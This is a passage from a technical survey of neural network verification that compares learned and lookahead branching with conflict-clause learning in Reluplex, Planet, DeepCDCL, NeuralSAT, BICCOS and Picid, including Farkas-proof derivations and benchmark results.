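Compared with polarity, the learned policy saved about 79 seconds per safety query and 21 per robustness query, so an agent would save as much time as its two hours (7,200 seconds) of training took after roughly 92 safety queries or 351 robustness queries. Compared with pseudo-impact, it would take roughly 11 safety queries or 18 robustness queries.

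The comparison with polarity is fairer, because a user with many related queries could use past experience in a much simpler way, by running all three fixed rules on a small sample and keeping the best. The learned policy is therefore most attractive to someone who expects hundreds of similar queries on the same networks, many of them hard enough to time out.

It is unclear how far the results extend beyond ACAS Xu. All the networks tested have the same 300-ReLU architecture, and Swisa and Katz trained separate agents for the safety and robustness setups, so they didn't show that an agent trained on one kind of query helps with another. ACAS Xu networks are also tiny by current standards, with about 13,000 parameters, while the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe includes an image classifier with 138 million. Swisa and Katz list transfer to other networks, more efficient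 training, and a reward that counts time as well as splits as future work.

An earlier learned policy did transfer between networks. In *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Lu and Kumar (2019) trained a graph neural network to imitate strong branching. It roughly halved the number of branches and the verification time on several convolutional networks, including some larger than those it was trained on.

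### Lookahead instead of training

Davis and colleagues argue that learned policies are usually tied to the kind of queries they were trained on. Their lookahead method needs no training because it tries out splits on the query being solved. In the Marabou tests above, adding lookahead raised the number of solved queries from 1,192 to 1,228 for BaBSR and from 1,174 to 1,201 for pseudo-impact. On NAP, BaBSR went from 30 solved queries to 47, but on two of the MNIST networks one of the rules did slightly worse with lookahead.

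Lookahead takes time to gather information on every query, whereas a trained agent does most of its computation in advance. With lookahead, one easy NAP query went from 0.2 seconds to 2.5, nearly all of it spent on lookahead itself, while a hard NN4Sys query went from 538 seconds to 66. The two approaches could also be combined, with a learned policy picking the candidates for lookahead to try.

Trial splits can also yield facts that remain useful after the verifier chooses its next split. In *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, Davis and Wu (2026) fix each undecided ReLU first in one phase and then in the other, much as iterative propagation does, but with only a quick bound-tightening pass each time. If one phase proves impossible, the verifier permanently fixes the ReLU in the other. If fixing one ReLU forces another into a particular phase, the verifier records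 that implication and uses it to close branches later. With this addition, Marabou and α,β-CROWN proved up to 34% more queries UNSAT.

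## Early conflict learning: Reluplex, Planet, DeepCDCL and NeuralSAT

When a branch of the search is infeasible, some combination of its phases is impossible, and that combination may recur in other branches. The search loop described so far does not record these combinations. SAT solvers have recorded similar conflicts since the 1990s using conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), and several groups have tried to apply it to neural networks.

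### How CDCL works

A SAT solver looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses. Each clause is a list of alternatives, called literals, and at least one of them must hold. In a network verifier, a literal gives the phase of one ReLU. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, work through an example that amounts to four clauses about five ReLUs:

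- ReLU 1 is inactive, or ReLU 2 is active.
- ReLU 1 is inactive, or ReLU 3 is active, or ReLU 5 is active.
- ReLU 2 is inactive, or ReLU 4 is active.
- ReLU 3 is inactive, or ReLU 4 is inactive.

Each decision the solver makes is a guess about a ReLU's phase and corresponds to a case split. Suppose it has made six decisions. The third made ReLU 5 inactive, the sixth made ReLU 1 active, and the others concern ReLUs that these clauses don't mention. After each decision, the solver applies unit propagation, which makes a clause's remaining literal true if all the others are false. Here, the first clause makes ReLU 2 active, the third makes ReLU 4 active and the second makes ReLU 3 active. This violates the fourth clause, so the solver has reached a conflict.

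A solver without learning would undo the sixth decision and try the other phase of ReLU 1. A CDCL solver traces the conflict back to the decisions that caused it. ReLU 3 became active because of ReLUs 1 and 5, and ReLU 4 became active because of ReLU 2, which followed from ReLU 1. Only two of the six decisions are therefore needed for the conflict, and the solver learns the conflict clause "ReLU 1 is inactive, or ReLU 5 is active". It then backjumps, undoing decisions 4, 5 and 6 together. ReLU 5 is still inactive from decision 3, so the new clause makes ReLU 1 inactive.

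The solver also restarts from time to time, dropping all its decisions and trying a different order. It keeps the learned clauses, because they follow from the query and hold whatever the order. (They can even remain valid for later queries, which Elsaleh and colleagues exploit.)

In a network verifier, most conflicts arise in the arithmetic, when the theory solver finds that the current phases are infeasible together although they violate no clause. The verifier then has no chain of clauses to trace back and needs another way to find which phases caused the conflict.

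### Why a clause has to be short

A clause with c literals forbids one combination of phases for c ReLUs. If the query has n undecided ReLUs, the other n − c can have any phase, so the clause excludes 2^(n−c) of the 2^n activation patterns, and removing one literal doubles that number.

The easiest clause to write down negates the whole decision trail, but in a plain tree search it prunes nothing new. If the trail has d decisions, the clause excludes 2^(n−d) patterns, which are exactly those in the branch the verifier has just closed. Every other branch takes the opposite phase in at least one of the d splits, so it already satisfies the clause.

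A shorter clause made from c of the same decisions excludes 2^(n−c) − 2^(n−d) patterns outside the closed branch. With ten ReLUs (n = 10) and a trail of six decisions (d = 6), the full clause excludes 16 patterns, all in the closed branch. If two of those decisions are enough to cause the conflict (c = 2), the shorter clause excludes 256 patterns, 240 of them outside the branch. The verifier may already have ruled out some of those 240, so the number of newly excluded patterns can be smaller.

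In the small network, suppose the query is y ≤ −0.5 and the verifier has made n2 inactive and then n1 inactive, which is infeasible. Negating the trail gives the clause "n1 is active, or n2 is active", which excludes only this pattern. But n1 being inactive is enough to cause the conflict, because y then equals n2, which can't be negative. The clause "n1 is active" therefore also excludes the pattern with n1 inactive and n2 active.

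A verifier with a trail of 40 or 50 decisions needs a procedure for finding the relevant ones, and that procedure has to take less time than the resulting short clause saves.

### Backjumping in Reluplex

Reluplex analysed conflicts in 2017 but made limited use of them. If bound tightening pushes a variable's lower bound above its upper bound, the current branch is infeasible and Reluplex can undo the latest split.

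Often the solver can undo more than one split. Katz and colleagues give an example with eight nested splits in which the contradictory bounds follow from split 5, but the solver discovers them only after split 8. It can then undo splits 8, 7 and 6 immediately. The contradiction still holds at split 5, so the solver moves on to that split's other phase. A plain search would first have tried the other phases of splits 8, 7 and 6, which all lead to the same contradiction.

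The ACAS Xu searches were deep enough for this to matter. For the property that took 1.5 million splits, the deepest nesting averaged 47 splits per network, and for another property it reached 69. Katz and colleagues list conflict analysis, tighter bounds and floating-point arithmetic among the techniques that significantly improved performance, but their ACAS Xu results don't separate the effects.

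Reluplex implements backjumping, but its paper describes no learned clauses. Backjumping uses the cause of a conflict only once, to decide how far to go back. If the same impossible combination of case splits comes up in another part of the search tree, the solver has to discover the contradiction again.

### Planet and elastic filtering

Ehlers's verifier Planet, also from 2017, did learn clauses. Ehlers modified the SAT solver MiniSat so that it chooses the phases, propagates clauses and learns from conflicts as usual. After each decision, Planet also tightens the neurons' bounds. When neither step fixes anything new, an LP solver checks the relaxation. If it is infeasible, Planet learns a conflict clause. (Duong and colleagues write that both Reluplex and Planet gave up the benefits of clause learning by handling the splits in the theory solver, but this doesn't fit Planet.)

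To shorten the clause, Planet uses a method from linear programming called elastic filtering:

1. Give each ReLU on the trail a slack variable, which allows the solution to violate that ReLU's chosen phase by some amount.
2. Minimise a weighted sum of the slacks.
3. Find the ReLU with the largest slack and set its slack to 0, so that the solution must respect its phase.
4. Solve again, and repeat step 3 until the linear program is infeasible.

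The phases enforced in step 3 are infeasible together, so the clause needs to rule out only that combination. In the small network with n1 and n2 both inactive, y ≤ −0.5 requires n1 to be at least 0.5. The smallest total slack is therefore 0.5, all of it on n1. Once Planet sets that slack to 0, the linear program becomes infeasible, and the clause is "n1 is active".

A clause with c literals takes c + 1 linear programs to find, on top of the one that revealed the conflict. The method is also greedy, so it may miss the shortest clause. SMT solvers normally use a cheaper method, but Ehlers suspects that it works less well here because so many of the relaxation's constraints don't depend on any phase choice. (Isac and colleagues later avoided the repeated LP calls by extracting clauses from proofs of infeasibility.)

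Planet can also learn clauses from feasible linear programs. It minimises the sum of the undecided ReLUs' outputs, and if the minimum is positive, those ReLUs can't all be inactive. DeepSoI does the same calculation for the phase pattern with every ReLU inactive. For y ≤ −0.5 in the small network, the minimum of n1 + n2 is 0.5, so Planet could learn "n1 is active, or n2 is active" before its first decision. On a large network, such a clause must include every undecided ReLU as well as the current trail, so it excludes very little.

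Ehlers tested Planet on 500 queries about a small network that predicts vehicle collisions, with a limit of one hour each. The optimiser Gurobi and the SMT solver Yices were far too slow on the original queries. When Ehlers added Planet's relaxation to their input, Gurobi became slightly faster than Planet on most queries, but Yices was still slower. Much of Planet's advantage over ordinary solvers must have come from the relaxation, since Gurobi did not have Planet's clause learning. The comparison is a little unfair to Planet because it spent most of its time in GLPK, a free LP solver that is less optimised than Gurobi.

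In a second test, on handwritten digits, Planet took under two minutes to prove that changing the inner pixels of one image of a 3 by up to 8% couldn't make the network classify it as a 4. With a limit of 12%, it timed out after four hours, and its output showed that it was learning long clauses. Elastic filtering can shorten a clause only if a few phases are enough to cause the conflict, which may not be the case on hard queries.

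Planet was also weak at choosing splits. It used MiniSat's general-purpose heuristic, and *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) notes that Planet had no rule of its own for prioritising splits.

### Learning in the background with DeepCDCL

*DEEPCDCL* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) combines elastic filtering with Marabou as the verifier and Z3 as the SAT solver. It is separate from the CDCL integration that Marabou 2.0's developers called ongoing work in the same year.

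Elastic filtering took so long that Liu and colleagues moved it out of the main search. Some threads search for a solution and put each infeasible trail in a shared pool. Other threads take the most recent trails from the pool, shorten them and put the resulting clauses in a second pool. At the start of each step, every search thread collects any new clauses, including those learned from other threads' conflicts. The search never waits for a clause, but a clause may arrive too late to be useful.

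DeepCDCL also changes elastic filtering. Bound tightening sometimes closes a branch that the linear program alone can't prove infeasible, and ordinary elastic filtering would then enforce one phase after another without success. DeepCDCL enforces all the phases first. If the linear program is still feasible, DeepCDCL gives up on that trail. Otherwise, it uses binary search to find a smaller set of phases.

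In one example, short clauses shrink the search tree dramatically. The network has two layers of 256 ReLUs, but the proof depends mainly on three of them, a, b and c:

- DeepCDCL finds that a can't be active.
- It finds that b can't be active while a is inactive, so b must be inactive.
- With b fixed as inactive, c can't be active.
- It finds that a and c can't both be inactive, so the query is UNSAT.

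On a single query with a perturbation size of 0.05, DeepCDCL visited 17 search states, while Marabou visited 179. The main experiments used three other perturbation sizes.

Those experiments compared DeepCDCL with Marabou on ACAS Xu and MNIST networks, giving each tool 20 threads. The ACAS Xu queries covered four properties on 45 networks and had a 30-minute limit. Liu and colleagues removed the 97 MNIST queries that a standard adversarial attack could solve, leaving 470 with a one-hour limit for each.

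| Queries | Extra SAT answers from DeepCDCL | Extra UNSAT answers from DeepCDCL |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | +2 | +47 |
| MNIST | −6 | +4 |

One ACAS Xu query finished 205 times faster than with Marabou, and one MNIST query finished 1,478 times faster. On MNIST, 75 queries were at least 25% faster.

The gains came mostly on UNSAT queries, as expected of a method that rules out combinations. On the MNIST SAT queries, DeepCDCL solved three that Marabou couldn't but missed nine that Marabou solved. Liu and colleagues explain that a DeepCDCL thread stays in an infeasible subtree until it has closed it, while Marabou's threads explore more widely. Also, only ten of DeepCDCL's 20 threads were searching, because the other ten were analysing conflicts.

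It is harder to say how much clause learning contributed to the 47 extra UNSAT answers on ACAS Xu, because DeepCDCL also splits the input region a limited number of times and uses slimmer data structures than Marabou, and Liu and colleagues didn't test it with clause learning turned off. They note that input splitting helps most when there are few inputs. ACAS Xu has five inputs, whereas MNIST has 784, and DeepCDCL gained only four UNSAT answers there. This difference would be expected if input splitting caused much of the ACAS Xu gain.

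### NeuralSAT

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer built NeuralSAT around a faster theory solver. It has one Boolean variable per ReLU, and after each decision the theory solver does three things:

1. It uses linear programming to check whether the decided phases are feasible.
2. It computes bounds on every neuron by passing linear inequalities through the network, and checks whether the output bounds rule out a violation.
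3. It fixes any phases that the new bounds settle.

The bound calculations use the same software library as α,β-CROWN and run on a GPU for large networks. Fixing phases from the bounds adds only about 4% to the running time on average.

NeuralSAT shortens a clause by replacing implied phases with the decisions that led to them, instead of using elastic filtering. On the small network with the query y ≥ 0.6, suppose it first decides that n1 is inactive. As before, this makes n2 inactive and leads to a conflict. The phase of n2 followed from that of n1, so NeuralSAT learns the clause "n1 is active". It backjumps to the start, where this clause fixes n1 as active. That case is also infeasible, and there are no decisions left to undo, so NeuralSAT returns UNSAT.

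The search covers the same two cases as plain splitting on n1, so the clause saves no work here. In general, this method takes almost no extra time, but it can remove only phases that the solver inferred. The theory solver reports that the current phases are infeasible without identifying the ones responsible. If the trail contains an irrelevant decision, NeuralSAT therefore has no information from the arithmetic that would let it exclude that decision from the clause.

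This makes restarts important. A clause that negates the whole trail is useless in the tree that produced it, but it can prune a new tree with a different order of splits. NeuralSAT restarts after exploring 300 branches or running for 50 seconds, and keeps all its clauses.

Duong and colleagues tested restarts on 60 hard UNSAT queries about networks that classify CIFAR10 photographs, with a 30-minute limit per query. NeuralSAT proved 58 of them with up to three restarts and 38 without any. The median number of decisions also fell by 9% with restarts, even though each restart repeats some work.

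Duong and colleagues present this result as evidence for combining clause learning with restarts, but both versions learned clauses, so the experiment measures only the effect of restarting. A restart also changes the order of splits, which could help a search that began badly even if it had learned no clauses. They argue that restarting without clauses would help only a little because it would be like rerunning the verifier with a different random seed. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

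### Did clause learning make NeuralSAT scale?

Duong and colleagues also argue that NeuralSAT's ability to handle much larger networks than Marabou shows the benefit of CDCL. The table gives results from their comparison, with SAT answers before the slash and UNSAT after it. A dash means the tool couldn't run on those networks.

| Benchmark | ReLUs per network | NeuralSAT | Marabou (2021) | Marabou (2022) | α,β-CROWN |
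|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 47 / 137 | 46 / 138 | 45 / 97 | 46 / 139 |
| MNIST | 500–1,500 | 23 / 34 | 20 / 35 | 18 / 29 | 22 / 56 |
| CIFAR10 | 17,000–62,000 | 43 / 144 | – | – | 42 / 148 |
| Residual networks | 11,000 | 23 / 38 | – | – | 23 / 49 |
| Hard CIFAR10 | 9,000–49,000 | 0 / 58 | – | – | 0 / 60 |

On the small networks, where both tools ran, clause learning gave NeuralSAT no clear advantage. The 2021 version of Marabou proved one more query UNSAT on each benchmark and ranked higher under the competition's scoring rules, which here gave ten points for an UNSAT answer and one for a SAT answer. The two tools solved the same number of queries on ACAS Xu, and NeuralSAT solved two more on MNIST. NeuralSAT also splits inputs on small problems such as ACAS Xu, so those queries are a poor test of clause learning.

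NeuralSAT and Marabou can't be compared on the large networks. For instance, Marabou reported errors on all the CIFAR10 queries, so those results aren't evidence that its search was too slow. NeuralSAT also calculated bounds faster and used a GPU, while Marabou ran on CPUs. The two versions of Marabou differed by 41 UNSAT answers on ACAS Xu, even though neither learned clauses.

α,β-CROWN is a better comparison because it uses the same family of bounds and also runs on a GPU. It had no clause learning at the time, yet it solved 585 queries in total and NeuralSAT solved 547. Its developers had tuned it for each benchmark, while NeuralSAT used the same settings throughout, so this doesn't show that clause learning was useless. But it does show that a verifier could scale to these networks without it.

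Duong and colleagues support their claim with the clause-length argument. In the largest network, with 62,464 ReLUs, learned clauses had 16 literals on average, so each could exclude 2^62,448 activation patterns. They conclude that the savings grow combinatorially with the size of the network. But the total number of patterns grows just as fast, so a clause with 16 literals excludes one pattern in 65,536 whatever the network's size. Whether 16 literals is short depends on the length of the trail, which they don't report. If the trail also had 16 decisions, the clause excluded nothing outside the branch that produced it.

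Later improvements to NeuralSAT came largely from techniques other than clause learning. In *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*, Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested the original version on 51 hard MNIST queries, and it solved four within 15 minutes each. An extended version solved about 12 times as many. It puts more effort into fixing phases without splits, by solving optimisation problems for selected ReLUs. It also uses restarts and explores many branches in parallel, adding the clauses learned in each round before the next. The original version already learned clauses, so clause learning alone can't explain the improvement, though the additions may have made the clauses more useful. Ladner and colleagues report that NeuralSAT came fourth of 13 tools in the 2026 competition.

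### Turning conflicts into cutting planes

BICCOS, introduced in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024), learns from infeasible branches without a SAT solver. It is part of α,β-CROWN and turns each conflict into a cutting plane, an extra linear constraint on the relaxation. The relaxation gives each undecided ReLU a number z between 0 (inactive) and 1 (active), so if ReLUs 1 and 3 can't both be inactive, the cut is z1 + z3 ≥ 1. This cut can tighten the bounds while both ReLUs are undecided, for instance by excluding z1 = z3 = 0.3, whereas unit propagation could use the fact only after one of them became inactive. Cuts also need to be short, so BICCOS drops some of the ReLUs whose splits improved the bound least, checks that the remaining phases are still infeasible, and repeats. On two sets of 200 queries about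 large image classifiers, BICCOS raised the number of UNSAT answers from 119 to 125 and from 135 to 140, compared with the same verifier using the same splitting rule but no cuts. These gains are modest, but they are easier to attribute to learning from conflicts than those of DeepCDCL or NeuralSAT. A basic version with only the shortened cuts achieved the same totals as the full method, which can also search several trees at once to find more cuts.

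## Conflict clauses taken from proofs: Picid

Planet and DeepCDCL shorten conflict clauses by solving extra linear programs. NeuralSAT avoids this work, but its theory solver doesn't identify which phases led to an arithmetic contradiction. Picid, a verifier built on Marabou, gets this information from a proof. When the simplex solver finds that a branch is infeasible, it has already combined some of the constraints into a contradiction. The clause needs to include only the phases that those constraints depend on.

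Isac, Refaeli and colleagues published the method in March 2025 in *Proof-Driven Clause Learning in Neural Network Verification*. A revised version from February 2026, *PICID*, reports a different set of experiments.

### What Marabou 2.0 supplied

Marabou 2.0 couldn't learn clauses in 2024, but it had two components that Picid would need. The first was a way to return quickly to an earlier search state. A CDCL solver often backjumps over many splits at once, so the verifier has to recover the bounds and phases it had at any earlier depth. Marabou 2.0 stores them in context-dependent data structures, an idea borrowed from the SMT solver CVC4. These structures save their contents when the search goes a level deeper and restore them when it backtracks. Wu and colleagues called this change a milestone in an "ongoing effort" to give Marabou a full CDCL mechanism.

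The other component was a proof module, which Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) had introduced in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. It was meant to protect users from bugs and rounding errors. Anyone can check a SAT answer by running the input through the network, but an ordinary UNSAT answer comes with nothing to check. In proof mode, Marabou builds a tree that mirrors its search. Each inner node records a case split, and each leaf contains a proof that its branch is infeasible. A program much simpler than Marabou can then check the whole tree. Isac and colleagues had already suggested using these proofs to learn conflict clauses.

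### Farkas proofs

Marabou represents the linear part of a query as a system of equations A·V = 0 with bounds l ≤ V ≤ u. V is the vector of variables, including the input and output of every ReLU, and each row of A gives the coefficients of one equation.

A Farkas proof is a list of multipliers w, one for each row. Multiplying the rows by w and adding them up gives a single equation:

c₁·x₁ + c₂·x₂ + … + cₙ·xₙ = 0

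To find the largest possible value of the left side, take the upper bound of each variable with a positive coefficient and the lower bound of each variable with a negative one:

maximum = Σ cᵢ·u(xᵢ) over cᵢ > 0, plus Σ cᵢ·l(xᵢ) over cᵢ < 0

If this maximum is negative, the left side cannot be 0, so the system has no solution. Farkas' lemma guarantees that every infeasible system has such a w. Simplex adds multiples of rows to other rows, so Marabou can find w by recording those multiples.

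In the small network, let b1 and b2 be the inputs to n1 and n2. The rows are:

- 2·x1 − b1 = 0
- x1 − x2 − b2 = 0
- y + n1 − n2 = 0

Suppose the query is y ≤ −0.5 and the verifier has made n2 and then n1 inactive. These splits lower the upper bounds of b1, n1, b2 and n2 to 0. The proof uses only the last row, with coefficient 1. Given the upper bounds of y and n1 and the lower bound of n2, the left side is at most −0.5 + 0 − 0 = −0.5, so the branch is infeasible.

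The proof uses three bounds: y ≤ −0.5 from the query, n2 ≥ 0, which holds for any ReLU, and n1 ≤ 0 from a split. Only the last depends on a split, so the conflict clause is "n1 is active". The proof doesn't use n2 ≤ 0 or b2 ≤ 0, the bounds added by the decision to make n2 inactive. Elastic filtering finds the same clause, but here the verifier only has to check which bounds the proof uses.

### Tracing derived bounds to their causes

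On a larger network, many of the bounds in a proof come from bound tightening instead of directly from the query or a split. The verifier has to trace these back to the splits that caused them.

If a bound follows from linear equations alone, this is easy. For each variable, Marabou stores one list of multipliers that explains the current lower bound and another for the upper bound. Whenever a bound improves, Marabou updates its list so that it still derives the bound directly from the query, the splits and any recorded lemmas. The lists therefore don't grow with the number of tightening steps.

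Some bounds depend on the ReLU function itself, and no combination of linear equations can explain them. For example, if a ReLU's input is at most 7 and its output is at most 5, then its input must also be at most 5. Marabou records each such step as a lemma, along with a Farkas proof of the bound it started from.

To derive a clause, the verifier works backwards from the contradiction:

1. Compute the combined equation from the leaf's multipliers.
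2. For each ReLU with a fixed phase, check whether the proof uses a constraint that this phase supplied. If so, add the phase to a list.
3. Find the lemmas that supplied other bounds in the proof.
4. Repeat these steps for each lemma's own proof. Consider only lemmas recorded earlier, so that the process can't go round in circles.
5. Negate the listed phases to get the conflict clause.

If a lemma fixes a ReLU's phase, the verifier passes that phase to the SAT solver and can treat it like any other phase in step 2. The verifier works out the cause later, if the SAT solver needs it.

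The query y ≥ 0.6 shows how this works. Suppose the SAT solver first makes n1 inactive and Marabou tightens bounds only forwards, as in the earlier examples. Then b1 ≤ 0, so x1 ≤ 0 and b2 ≤ 0, and a lemma makes n2 inactive. The left side of −y − n1 + n2 = 0 is now at most −0.6, so the equation cannot hold. The proof uses n2 ≤ 0 but no bound that came directly from the split on n1, so the conflict clause is "n2 is active".

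The SAT solver can also request the reason why n2 became inactive. The rows give b2 = b1/2 − x2, so b2 ≤ 0 follows from b1 ≤ 0, which came from the split on n1. The reason clause is "n1 is active, or n2 is inactive". Together, the two clauses force both neurons to be active. Then y = −x1 − x2 ≤ 0, so the query is UNSAT.

### Removing phases the proof doesn't need

An infeasible system can have many Farkas proofs, and some use more bounds than necessary. In the first example, subtracting 0.1 times the second row gives

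y + n1 − n2 − 0.1·x1 + 0.1·x2 + 0.1·b2 = 0

The left side is at most −0.3, so this is also a valid proof. But it uses b2 ≤ 0, which came from the split on n2, so the resulting clause would be "n1 is active, or n2 is active". This clause excludes only the branch the verifier has just closed.

The proof still works without the phase of n2. If we use the upper bound of 1 that b2 had before the split, the maximum rises from −0.3 to −0.2, which is still negative.

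In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) use the same idea to shrink Marabou's proofs. For each lemma that a proof depends on, they calculate how much the maximum would rise without it. They then remove lemmas, starting with those that have the smallest effect, as long as the proof remains valid. Picid adapts this analysis to derive its clauses.

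Their experiments suggest that most of what a verifier deduces never contributes to a contradiction. On ACAS Xu, the average proof contained about 302,000 Farkas proofs, counting both leaves and lemmas. Tracing dependencies backwards reduced this to about 59,000, and removing unnecessary lemmas reduced it further to about 53,000. On a benchmark with max-pooling and leaky ReLUs, the same two steps removed only 24% and then 37%. These reductions are in proof size, not clause length. Tracing alone increased the verifier's average running time by at most 13% on any of the six benchmarks, which indicates that the backward analysis is fast enough to run at every leaf.

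The 2025 version of the clause-learning paper describes another way to shorten clauses. It removes some phases, starting with those from the most recent decisions, and checks whether the same multipliers still give a contradiction. This is faster than solving a new linear program, but it can keep a phase that a different proof would not need.

### How CaDiCaL and Marabou work together

Picid does its true-or-false reasoning with CaDiCaL, a widely used SAT solver described in *CaDiCaL 2.0* (Biere, Faller and colleagues, 2024). Marabou is the theory solver. The two communicate through IPASIR-UP, a standard interface for attaching a theory solver to a SAT solver. CaDiCaL starts with only the constraint that each ReLU is either active or inactive, and Marabou supplies all other information about the network.

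The search works as follows:

1. CaDiCaL requests a decision, and Marabou returns a ReLU and a phase.
2. CaDiCaL opens a new decision level and notifies Marabou, which saves its state and fixes the phase by changing bounds.
3. CaDiCaL requests propagations. Marabou runs its arithmetic and returns any phases that now follow.
4. If Marabou has found a contradiction, it returns a conflict clause.
5. CaDiCaL analyses the conflict, requesting reasons for propagated phases where it needs them. It then backjumps, and Marabou restores the bounds and phases from the earlier level.

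If CaDiCaL finds a complete set of phases that satisfies all its clauses, Marabou checks whether they are consistent with the arithmetic constraints. The search can end sooner if Marabou finds a solution that satisfies every ReLU exactly, because the query is then SAT even if CaDiCaL hasn't chosen all the phases. Stopping early is safe for an ordinary query because every learned clause follows from the network and the property, so a true solution can't violate one. If the user has added clauses as part of the property, Marabou also has to check the solution against those.

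This division of labour would in principle let developers replace CaDiCaL with another SAT solver that supports the same interface. It also lets Marabou control the splits even though CaDiCaL runs the search.

### Choosing splits from recent conflicts

To pick a split, Marabou combines one of its existing rules with VSIDS (variable state independent decaying sum), a heuristic from SAT solving. VSIDS scores each phase or ReLU, adding 1 whenever that phase or ReLU appears in a new conflict clause. After a fixed number of clauses, the solver halves all the scores or resets them to 0, so recent conflicts count for more. For example, after two halvings, a ReLU that appeared in eight old clauses has a score of 2, which is lower than the score of a ReLU that has appeared in three clauses since then.

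Unlike polarity and pseudo-impact, VSIDS favours neurons that repeatedly appear in conflicts. If a few neurons cause most of the conflicts, splitting on them early should close branches sooner. The score is no help before the first conflict, which is one reason to combine it with another rule. The 2025 paper reports that Marabou picks the highest-scoring choice, but not how Marabou weighs VSIDS against the other rule.

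### The 2025 experiments: how much do the clauses help?

The 2025 version compared clause learning with "Vanilla Marabou", Isac and colleagues' name for the tool without several features that don't yet work with proofs.

The first benchmark had 2,340 queries about neural networks that steer a robot, 2,126 of them SAT and 214 UNSAT. Every configuration solved every query. All three versions with clause learning also used VSIDS and restarts.

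| Configuration | Average seconds, SAT | Average seconds, UNSAT |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla Marabou | 0.054 | 8.29 |
| Clauses that negate all current phases | 0.094 | 3.18 |
| Clauses from Gurobi | 0.091 | 3.09 |
| Clauses from proofs | 0.066 | 2.34 |

Clauses from proofs made UNSAT queries about 3.5 times faster and SAT queries about 22% slower. Most of the improvement on UNSAT queries didn't depend on the proofs, since clauses that negate all the current phases saved 5.1 of the 6 seconds. UNSAT queries ran 1.36 times faster with clauses from proofs than with these longer clauses. The longer clauses prune nothing new in a plain tree search, so their benefit must have another source, perhaps restarts, VSIDS or CaDiCaL's own conflict analysis.

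The Gurobi version took its clauses from a minimal infeasible set of constraints, meaning one that becomes feasible if any constraint is removed. It was slower than the proof-based version, but it also used a different LP solver, so the comparison doesn't show whether the clauses made it slower.

The second benchmark was the usual set of 180 ACAS Xu queries, with a limit of 30 hours each. Vanilla Marabou solved 175, and every version with clause learning solved all 180. The averages below cover the queries that all configurations solved.

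| Configuration | Average seconds, SAT | Average seconds, UNSAT |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla Marabou | 1,114 | 8,432 |
| Clauses from proofs | 541 | 3,246 |
| … with VSIDS | 506 | 3,222 |
| … with restarts | 521 | 2,927 |
| … with VSIDS and restarts | 465 | 2,806 |
| … with extra clause shortening | 540 | 3,540 |

On ACAS Xu, clause learning without VSIDS or restarts made UNSAT queries 2.6 times faster, and adding both heuristics raised the speedup to 3 times. The two heuristics therefore can't explain most of the gain on ACAS Xu, even if they explain much of it on the robot networks. Nobody ran the long clauses on ACAS Xu, so it is unclear how much of the gain there came from making clauses short.

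The extra shortening step made UNSAT queries 9% slower. The step takes time at every conflict, and a clause taken from a proof may already be short enough.

### Activation patterns and the full version of Marabou

Isac and colleagues' third benchmark consists of queries about neural activation patterns (NAPs), which specify the phases of selected neurons. In the simplest queries, the verifier looks for an input that follows a pattern associated with one class but receives a different label. In harder ones, the input must also not follow certain patterns associated with other classes.

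Clause learning suits the harder queries because "the input does not follow this pattern" means that at least one of the listed neurons is in the opposite phase. This condition is already a clause, so the user can pass it directly to the SAT solver. To express the same condition for NeuralSAT, Isac and colleagues had to modify the networks to expose the hidden neurons as outputs.

This time they compared clause learning with NeuralSAT and the full version of Marabou. Each query had one processor and a two-hour limit. The table shows how many queries each tool solved.

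| Query | Total | Clause learning | Full Marabou | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows one pattern | 235 | 37 | 47 | 188 |
| Follows one, avoids one | 912 | 396 | 239 | 506 |
| Follows one, avoids two | 1,020 | 612 | 408 | 156 |
| Same, with narrower input ranges | 1,020 | 1,020 | 1,020 | 1,018 |

All the answers in the first three rows were SAT. Clause learning solved fewer queries than full Marabou when there was no pattern to avoid, but 66% more when there was one and 50% more when there were two. This fits the idea that clause learning benefits from properties that already contain clauses. NeuralSAT found its violations with a built-in adversarial attack, and it solved none of the queries in these rows with the attack turned off.

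All the answers in the last row were UNSAT, where clause learning should be strongest. Full Marabou solved these queries in 10 seconds on average, compared with 430 for clause learning and 766 for NeuralSAT. Isac and colleagues suspect that the narrower input ranges made Marabou's symbolic bound tightening especially effective. Clause learning came nowhere near making up for the loss of this feature on these queries.

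### The 2026 results and their baseline

The 2026 version compares Picid with proof-producing Marabou on four benchmarks. Picid solved more UNSAT queries on every benchmark and was 2.5 to 6 times as fast on them. The SAT results were mixed. Picid was 4.2 times as fast on one benchmark but took about 1.8 times as long on another. Like DeepCDCL, it found fewer violations than Marabou on MNIST (30 compared with 37).

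These speedups don't mean that Picid is 2.5 to 6 times faster than the Marabou most people use, because proof mode lacks several of the standard tool's features:

- **Network-level bound tightening.** The 2025 paper turns symbolic bound tightening off and lists support for abstract interpretation, the family of methods that includes Marabou's default DeepPoly analysis, as future work.
- **Parallel solving.** Marabou's parallel modes didn't support proofs in 2024, and Isac's tutorial from July 2026 still says that proof production doesn't work with Split-and-Conquer.
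- **Proofs for preprocessing.** Marabou can still simplify the query before the search, but in the 2022 design the proof starts only after this step and doesn't cover it.

The 2025 paper doesn't say whether DeepSoI was on during the experiments, which could matter a great deal for SAT queries.

Producing proofs also takes time and memory. In the 2022 experiments on ACAS Xu, proof production added 5.7% to Marabou's running time on average, but unsupported features were already off, so this figure excludes the effect of losing them. Memory can be a bigger problem. In the proof-minimization study, ordinary proof-producing Marabou ran out of memory on 57 of 180 ACAS Xu queries, with 16 GB for each. When Isac and colleagues added backward tracing and deleted unused lemmas, no query ran out of memory and the number of UNSAT answers rose from 82 to 107. The analysis that shortens clauses can therefore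 also make proof production more practical.

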